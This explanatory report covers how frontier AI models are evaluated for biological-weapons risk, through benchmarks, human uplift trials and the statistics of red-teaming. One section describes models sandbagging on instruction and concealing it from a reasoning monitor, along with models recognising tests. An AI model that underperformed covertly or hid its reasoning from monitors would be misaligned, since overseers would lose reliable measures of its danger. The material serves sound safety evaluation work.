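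Astra also stayed below the thresholds on the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the higher level. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. For the three newest tests, it consulted 14 outside experts and acknowledges that setting a threshold was difficult. Because the thresholds are this uncertain, a score of 0.59 would be little more reassuring than one of 0.61.

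### Whether the scores measure danger

People who doubt that language models make biological weapons much easier to build have a serious objection to all these tests. Laboratory work involves physical skills that people learn by practising, and a written question can't show whether a novice would acquire them. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and might not get them even with the help of a model that answers every question correctly. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without being noticed.

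An attacker also has to get every step right. If a novice with a model's help had a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, with no second attempts, the chance of completing all ten would be about 35% (0.9^10). Real attackers could repeat failed steps, which would improve their chances, but they might also miss an early mistake that ruined later steps. Most written tests cover one problem at a time, so they provide little evidence about how well an attacker would recover from failures or catch early mistakes.

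Ho and Berg think these objections have some force but may be overstated. They reply that much tacit knowledge is not physical, that the experts they cite do not treat hand skills as far more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. The last reply is strongest for threat models involving trained scientists, but it does little to show that a written test measures the danger from beginners, who lack both access and training.

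Defenders of the tests can accept most of the objections and still argue that low scores are informative. If an attacker must complete a certain step, and the model can't help with even an easy version of it, then the model probably can't guide the attacker through the whole process. The test can support this conclusion without covering the other steps. OpenAI reasons this way about its protein test, which it describes as a more constrained task than designing something new.

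This argument assumes that the attacker needs the model for the step being tested, and that the test is easier than the real task in the ways that matter. Testers should check both assumptions, and ProtocolQA shows how both can fail. Astra scored below the experts on it, but, as Ho and Berg observe, a beginner doesn't need a model to find mistakes inserted into a published procedure when the correct version is available. OpenAI was right not to treat this low score as ruling out help for novices, given the results on the other three tests.

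A high score can't prove that a model would enable an attack, but it can be reason enough to act, because waiting for proof could be disastrous. Ho and Berg found that the evaluations available in 2025 did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger.

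That seems reasonable as long as the burden of the precautions is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because stronger safeguards can obstruct legitimate research, and a test that every new model passes can't help a developer decide which models need them. Both sides' arguments therefore imply that written tests were most useful while models failed them. Now that models pass, developers need harder tests and randomised trials with people to learn much more.

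### Weak elicitation

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. Poor instructions, missing tools or too little reasoning time can lower a capable model's score. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better methods might reveal abilities that its tests missed.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, describes a task that the reviewers suspected of understating the model's ability. Anthropic gave people two to three hours to design and model RNA sequences. It gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to be able to replace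 a team of world-class specialists.

The cost comparison is rough because an hour of a scientist's time and a million tokens are very different things. As a better check, the reviewers suggested giving the model more computing resources to see whether its score rises. If it scores 40% with one million tokens, 41% with four million and 41% with 16 million, the number of tokens is probably not the limit. If its score rises from 40% to 60%, the original score understated what the model can do, and the new one may too.

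Reading the transcripts can reveal simpler faults. The International Network advises testers to look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to compare their scores with the developer's. A large gap can mean that a hosting company is running a degraded copy of the model. Faults can also inflate a score, for example when a model finds the answers online.

A suspiciously low score is worth investigating. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Only one was correct, but the instructions did not say so. Astra scored 0.0%, with and without refusals. Picking one protein at random should give about 20%, so the score probably reflects how Astra approached the task more than how much biology it knew. OpenAI also found a problem in the transcripts, where some earlier versions of the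 model had worked out from a label containing "single_true" that only one answer was correct.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

Testers can get a falsely low score by eliciting a model's abilities poorly, but a model could also produce one by deliberately giving wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need some sign that it was in a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and some reason to do badly. Better instructions might not help, because the model would be choosing not to follow them.

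Developers were already checking for these problems in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared model reports and found that Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4 for sandbagging and awareness of its situation, and that Google DeepMind had tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason about itself and its environment.

More recent models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, so the rates in biology tests could be different. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will underperform on it. Apollo concluded only that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves.

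Counting these remarks will miss cases in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can conclude less from the absence of such remarks when a model has more control over what it writes.

OpenAI tested sandbagging directly by telling models to do badly on 400 questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model read the written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The general monitor OpenAI uses in its products, which also saw the answers, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably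 could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

A loss of 16 percentage points from Astra's unadjusted scores would put the model below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, though not on the Virology Capabilities Test. But Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning, but didn't tell it to hide anything, the monitor caught about as many errors as before. The experiment shows that Astra can conceal sandbagging, but provides no evidence that it does so on its own initiative.

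The experiment also served as a positive control for the monitors, because OpenAI knew the errors were deliberate and could count how many each monitor missed. Other checks do not depend on the model's written reasoning. Testers can look for a model that fails easy questions while answering harder ones on the same subject, or that scores far below its predecessor. They can also train a copy of the model on correct answers to similar questions. If its score jumps after very little training, the ability was probably there already. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model could underperform consistently and a little training might teach it something new.

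For Astra, sandbagging matters most on the four biology tests that measure help with new threats, because OpenAI relied on low scores there to conclude that the model had not reached the higher danger level. OpenAI ran its sandbagging experiment on the multiple-choice benchmark and a programming test. Repeating it on the four biology tests would show whether the monitors can detect deliberate failure there.

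## Trials of whether people do better with a model's help

An uplift trial tests whether people do better with a model's help than without it. A model can outscore most virologists on a written test and still be little help to a beginner, who may not know what to ask it or may not notice when it is wrong.

### How an uplift trial works

Organisers recruit people who resemble the attackers in their threat model, such as students with no laboratory experience. They then randomly assign each person to a group that can use the model and the internet or to a control group that can use only the internet. If people chose their own group, the most skilled might all choose the model, and the organisers couldn't tell whether that group did better because of the model or because of its members' skill.

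The group with the model and the group without it get the same task and the same amount of time. The task has to be a safe stand-in for weapons work, such as growing a harmless virus or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, since a grader who expects the model to help may be more generous to its users. The difference between the groups' results, allowing for chance, is the uplift. This comparison is missing from the chats that scientists gave The New York Times, which had no control group, and from benchmarks, which test the model without a user.

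Trials of AI can go wrong in some new ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that members of the control group may use a chatbot anyway, which makes the groups more alike and hides some of the uplift. A developer may also update the model halfway through. Organisers can block AI websites and the AI summaries in search engines, and fix the model's version in advance.

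### The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Eight experts then scored the plans for biology or logistics, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and his colleagues combined the scores so that a plan weak in either did badly.

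Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up 64% of the time (p = 0.64), so the result was not significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help plan such an attack, but twelve teams are too few to support such a firm conclusion. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have lowered the average score by as much as 1.2 points or raised it by as much as 0.8. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly tested its safeguards.

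The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than the models. RAND added three teams that all had a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all 15. The third, a team of skilled jailbreakers, scored highest, but the researchers attributed this to its careful reading of scientific papers. The experts also didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

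OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. They all answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

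That conclusion depended on a statistical correction. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For example, five measures on five tasks for two groups would make 50 comparisons and lower the threshold to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would not have required the correction.

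Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the RAND and OpenAI experiments were both too limited to be conclusive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found nothing reassuring in OpenAI's analysis. He argued that real attackers could work together for much longer, and that even a tiny effect could be disastrous with biological weapons.

The critics are right that a non-significant result doesn't show that a model has no effect. OpenAI wrote that its trial was large enough to detect only very large effects. But the footnote doesn't prove that GPT-4 helped either, because researchers who pick out a significant measure after seeing all the results will sometimes find effects that aren't real. They can avoid this by naming one main outcome before the trial, then reporting the range of effects that fits the data.

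The right significance threshold is harder to determine. OpenAI argued that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, which favours a lenient threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, rather than the usual 0.05. That standard suits a paper announcing a discovery, but it would make real uplift easier to miss in a test meant to give early warning of danger.

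### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

Neither trial required laboratory work. As METR (2026) explains, it was still unclear in early 2025 whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the separate safety filters switched off.

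The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff tested samples from both groups together without knowing whose they were.

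Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The first rate was 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

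The partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, people with models succeeded more often than the control group (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059) and finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, more people succeeded with models than without. These gains could matter, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in 16.

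After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it depends on the assumptions used to pool very different tasks, and it describes novices using the models of mid-2025.

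Judging whether an effect of that size matters requires relating success in the laboratory to the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to do this. Forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is informed guesswork, but it suggests that even a large uplift in the laboratory might raise the risk of an outbreak by much less.

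The models may have helped so little partly because novices learn some skills better by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND and reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. The advice was especially bad on assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

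### How a small trial can miss a large effect

Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with a model's help would complete the three central tasks. At those rates, about 150 people would have been enough to detect the difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A small trial can miss a large effect when few people succeed at the task. Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete a difficult task with the internet alone and 20% can with a model. If a company tests 20 people in each group, on average one person will succeed without the model and four will succeed with it. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small numbers, gives that result a one-sided p-value of 0.17, which is not significant. Only about one in five such trials would produce a significant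 result, so the company would probably report "no significant uplift" even though the model quadruples beginners' chances of success.

Suppose the company instead uses an easier task, which 40% of people can complete without the model and 80% can complete with it. The typical result is eight successes without the model and 16 with it, which has a p-value of about 0.01. Although the model only doubles the success rate, a trial with the same 40 people would detect the effect more often than not.

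The company would need roughly 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fourfold effect on the difficult task. It could also score intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, because more people complete those. A short pilot would help it choose a task that some people can finish without help but most can't.

### Why later trials give different answers

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems that people can solve on a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

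The 4.16 is an odds ratio, while Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. In the trial that reported 4.16, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a ratio of 3.4. The gap between the two trials is therefore smaller than the difference between 4.16 and 1.42, though still large.

The tasks probably explain much of the gap. Someone with a written question can copy the model's answer, but someone with a dish of dying cells has to recognise the problem, describe it and then carry out the advice. The size of the uplift also depends heavily on what the control group already has. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit on one of their eight sets of tasks, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

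Models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Some participants evidently ignored or overruled good advice. A benchmark can therefore overstate how much a model helps people today, although people may get closer to the model's score as they learn to use it.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and concluded that safeguards barely hinder misuse. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because participants were answering biology test questions, many of which a model has little reason to refuse, and nobody asked them to obtain forbidden weapons instructions.

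Developers have mostly tested whether a model helps people write better plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, but no statistical test. Because the groups were so small, one or two unusually good plans could change either figure considerably.

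In April 2026, Anthropic reported two further trials in its model report for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any of which would ruin the procedure. Nobody avoided all 18. The 12 people with a version of Mythos that did not refuse requests made 4.3 mistakes on average, and Anthropic reported that their procedures were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that fewer than 1.8 mistakes would be concerning.

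Results from earlier models show why small differences between trials mean little. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 mistakes on average, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model was not necessarily worse, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours and the Opus 4.6 group had three. Chance could also explain the gap, because each group had only about ten people.

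In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but does not describe a control group that worked without the model. The graders had to estimate the model's contribution from the finished plans instead of measuring it against a control group's results.

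These trials differ in their tasks, their participants and the resources available to their control groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different designs. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

### Expert users

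A model that doubles a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% may be less dangerous than one that raises a virologist's from 40% to 50%. The expert's relative gain is smaller, but the second model helps ten more experts in every hundred succeed, while the first helps only one more beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about states, which may gain relatively little from a model but have the staff and equipment to exploit small improvements. Trials should therefore report results for experts and novices separately.

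In the OpenAI trial, experts appeared to gain more than students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The students' smaller gain might be due to the refusals, their lack of knowledge, or both. OpenAI would have had to give both groups the same version to find out.

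Expertise can help people use a model because they ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers, but it may also leave the model with less to add. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and they typically judged that it saved them meaningful time. None gave it the top rating, which was for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field.

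People's ratings of how much models help are a poor substitute for a trial. In the laboratory trial, people who used models found them less helpful as the weeks passed, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. At least one group was probably misjudging the models. The main trials with experts have tested only written work, so there is little evidence about how much a model helps a trained virologist in the laboratory.

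### What limits these trials

A stand-in task leaves out parts of an attack. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and they let people attempt the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process. Their result could overstate what a lone attacker would achieve, but it could also leave out help that a model might give with buying equipment or avoiding detection.

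Participants may not try as hard as a determined attacker, who might use a model much more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues paid most of those doing written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. They point out that this left people little reason to cheat, but it also left them little reason to persist with a difficult problem. Hong and colleagues paid a completion bonus, yet 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to them. Organisers could pay for results and train people for longer, but they would then be studying more capable users than the average beginner.

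Participants given more time do not necessarily use it. OpenAI allowed five hours, but the typical participant took about three, and only two of the 100 failed to finish. An attacker with a similar plan might spend another month checking it. Organisers can record progress at regular intervals to see whether the gap between participants with and without the model is still growing when the trial ends.

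Trials with people are also expensive, and security adds to the cost. OpenAI ran background checks on all participants, supervised the experts in person and took away their phones. Every trial on weapons also teaches a new group of people something about the subject. OpenAI limited this by basing each task on a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one working method. Even so, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic in September 2026 to scale up its evaluations with people.

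The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, and developers have released several generations of models since. Repeating the trial for each one would take months. Comparing the advice that old and new models give is quicker. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. Novices might therefore do better with a current model, but only another laboratory trial could show how many more of them would finish.

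## How much a clean result or a single failure proves

A test with too few prompts can miss a dangerous failure, just as a trial with too few people can miss a large effect. Suppose a tester sends a model 520 dangerous requests, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public prompt set, and gets no harmful output. This is a null result. Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes and that the prompts are independent, meaning that the reply to one doesn't help predict the reply to another.

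### What a clean sheet rules out

A clean sheet can't show that a model never fails, but it makes high failure rates implausible. If the model fails on a share *p* of such prompts, its chance of getting through all 520 without a failure is (1 − *p*)^520. At a failure rate of 2%, that chance is about 0.003%, so the tester can safely dismiss a rate that high. The usual convention is to dismiss every rate at which a clean sheet would have less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound:

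(1 − *p*)^520 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

This is about one failure in 174 prompts.

When *p* is small, a shortcut for the upper bound is 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 520 prompts, this gives roughly 0.58%. Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report on more than 30 patients gives a complication rate of zero.

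The chance that the failure rate is below 0.57% depends partly on how plausible a higher rate was before the test, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating such prior knowledge, and warns that using the upper bound in later calculations to be cautious can have the opposite effect. For example, a developer might have an old model that failed on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one that failed on none of 100. The new model's upper bound is about 3%, which is higher than the old model's observed rate of 2%, so a developer who treated the bound as an estimate would keep the model that is known to fail.

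For rare failures, a clean sheet on 520 prompts is weak evidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass the test 59% of the time, because 0.999^520 ≈ 0.59. To cut this chance below 5%, the tester would need

ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 prompts.

If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, so a prompt set of ordinary size can be adequate for finding common failures.

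### Weighing a clean sheet against one failure

Testers often want to know which of two descriptions fits a model better, such as "fails once in 1,000 prompts" or "fails once in 2,000". They can compare the two with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result under the less safe description divided by its probability under the safer one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. To update their beliefs, testers multiply the odds they gave the less safe description before the test by this ratio.

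Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% because claims of a halved failure rate are common in safety reports. On 520 prompts, the less safe model has a 59.4% chance of no failures and the safer one has a 77.1% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. After a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should put the chance of the higher rate at 44%. If the model instead fails on exactly one prompt, the ratio is 1.54 and the chance rises to 61%.

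Kaur also expresses these results in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 0.375 bits and the single failure 0.625, so neither should change anyone's mind much.

These figures depend heavily on which two failure rates the tester compares. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better might compare the old rate with half that rate. A government worried about weapons might instead compare a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails once in a million. The second model would get a clean result 99.9% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.594/0.999, or about 0.59. That is 0.75 bits of evidence, twice as much as when the rates differ by half. A single failure provides 9.2 bits and multiplies the odds that the model is the less safe one by almost 600, because the safer model would hardly ever fail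 during the test.

The table gives the evidence from 520 prompts for four pairs of failure rates. The first three rows are Kaur's, and the fourth uses the same formulas.

| Failure rates compared | Clean sheet | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the safer model | 2.77 bits for the safer model |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 bits for the safer model | 0.625 bits for the less safe model |
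| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.038 bits for the safer model | 0.963 bits for the less safe model |
| 0.1% and 0.0001% | 0.75 bits for the safer model | 9.2 bits for the less safe model |

In the first row, even a single failure is evidence that the model has the lower failure rate. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts on average, and a 0.5% rate about 2.6, so one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. Kaur calculates that, when one rate is half the other, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker if it is below.

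The fourth row fits most public arguments about weapons better than the second. People who publish an alarming transcript are usually disputing a claim that the model is safe, and few of them care whether its failure rate has halved. One failure can nearly settle that dispute if an expert has confirmed that the reply is harmful.

Kaur's pessimism about very rare failures depends less on the choice of models to compare. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could reasonably run. If the less safe model fails less than about once in 72,000 prompts, a run of that size with no failures can't even halve the odds that the tested model is the less safe of the two. Comparing the less safe model with a perfect one instead moves the limit only to about once in 144,000. Nobody knows whether weapons failures in current models are that rare, and Kaur does not claim they are. If they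 are, enlarging the prompt set will not help much, and a developer will need other kinds of evidence.

### Why related prompts count for less

Few prompt sets contain 520 independent prompts. Their writers often start from a few dozen templates and reword each one several times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine refusals add little evidence. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

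design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family of related prompts. The correlation ρ is 0 if replies within a family are unrelated and 1 if all prompts in a family always get the same result. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a family. The design effect is 1.9, so the prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%. With a correlation of 1, the test effectively has only 52 independent prompts and the bound is nearly 6%. These adjusted bounds are approximate. Any positive correlation makes a result with no failures more likely, and therefore less informative.

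A tester who finds no failures can't measure the correlation between them, because there are none to show whether they cluster. In *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) followed 2,424 young children who received a total of 10,249 dental treatments. They reached parents after 8,548 of the treatments and found no adverse event that the varnish had caused. A child who tolerates the varnish once will probably tolerate it again, so the treatments were not independent. They therefore published three upper bounds on the rate of such events: 0.035% for a correlation of 0, 0.092% for 0.5 and 0.148% for 1. Red-teamers could easily publish bounds for a range of correlations too. They could also measure the correlation on a weaker model that sometimes fails, although its failures might cluster differently.

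Repeated responses to the same prompt are related too, and mixing up prompts and responses can make a result impossible to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported that four of them drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But as Kaur points out, Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the total could be from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. The missing rate per response is more relevant for predicting what users will see.

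### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, the prompts are too closely related to count as separate trials. An expert who chooses each message after reading the last reply may get 100 refusals because of one mistaken idea about how to approach the model. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial. To run a second, the organisers would have to start again with a tester who has not seen the first one's notes.

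One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. The amount depends on how often such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and how often it succeeds against a safe one. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%. A campaign then fails 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 90% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely if the model is safe, which gives 3.17 bits of evidence that it is. A tester using fixed prompts to distinguish a 0.1% model failure rate from a 0.05% one would need to run about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same amount of evidence.

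Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models as well. The likelihood ratio for a failed campaign is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and the evidence shrinks to 0.58 bits. A successful campaign provides even less evidence, 0.08 bits, because it would probably have succeeded either way. Campaigns can succeed this often against safe models when testers count any alarming paragraph as a success, or when they have far more skill and inside information than the attackers in the threat model. Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, so another success by the same team would reveal little about whether the next model was safer.

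A red-teaming campaign that finds no failures shows little if the team does not know how often it detects unsafe models. The model may be safe, or the team may be bad at finding this kind of failure. A positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous property, helps to distinguish these explanations. The testers attack the control in the same way, ideally without knowing which model it is, and count how often they succeed.

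A few successes on the control are weak evidence of a high detection rate. In the invented campaign plan, four pairs of testers first attack an older model with a known weakness. If all four find it, the observed detection rate is 100%, but four pairs with a true rate of only 47% would all succeed 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate that low. If the detection rate were 47% on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones, each campaign that found nothing would provide only 0.77 bits of evidence that the model is safe.

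The control also has to resemble the model under test. If the control's weakness is an old jailbreak that every tester knows, finding it doesn't show that the team could find a new one. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would be harder to catch than the control, so the detection rate measured on the control would be too high for that model.

The second detection rate, how often testers report success against a safe model, is harder to measure because nobody can be certain that any model is safe. A practical substitute for a safe model is one trained on data without the relevant weapons knowledge. If testers still report success against it, they are probably counting wrong or useless answers. If no such model is available, Kaur suggests assuming the rate is high, which gives a cautious estimate of how strongly a failed campaign indicates that a model is safe.

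### Attackers don't choose prompts at random

The main objection to using a failure rate is that attackers search for failures, so two models with the same average rate can present very different risks. Suppose there are a million possible prompts. One model fails on every prompt once in 100,000 attempts, while the other always fails on ten of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of one in 100,000, and either would almost certainly pass a 520-prompt test. An attacker would need about 100,000 attempts to get one harmful answer from the first model, which gives the developer plenty of time to notice. An attacker who finds one of the second model's ten prompts will succeed with it every time and can share it with others.

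Kaur accepts that finding no failures in one population of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in another, unless the tester can explain why the two should be similar. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This comparison is of limited help for weapons misuse because the real messages came from ordinary use, and benchmark prompts could be unlike ordinary messages but still resemble what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

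Average rates still matter for a service with many users. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day, it will produce one harmful reply a day on average. But the average doesn't show whether a determined person could get such a reply on demand. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring each prompt's failure rate separately.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five open-weight models. When each model always chose its most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers allowed some randomness and collected 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. The safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

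Collecting 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, collected replies from the altered version, and gave each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply from the original model / probability of the same reply from the altered model

The average of these weights, with harmless replies counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful replies in 500, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would probably contain no failures.

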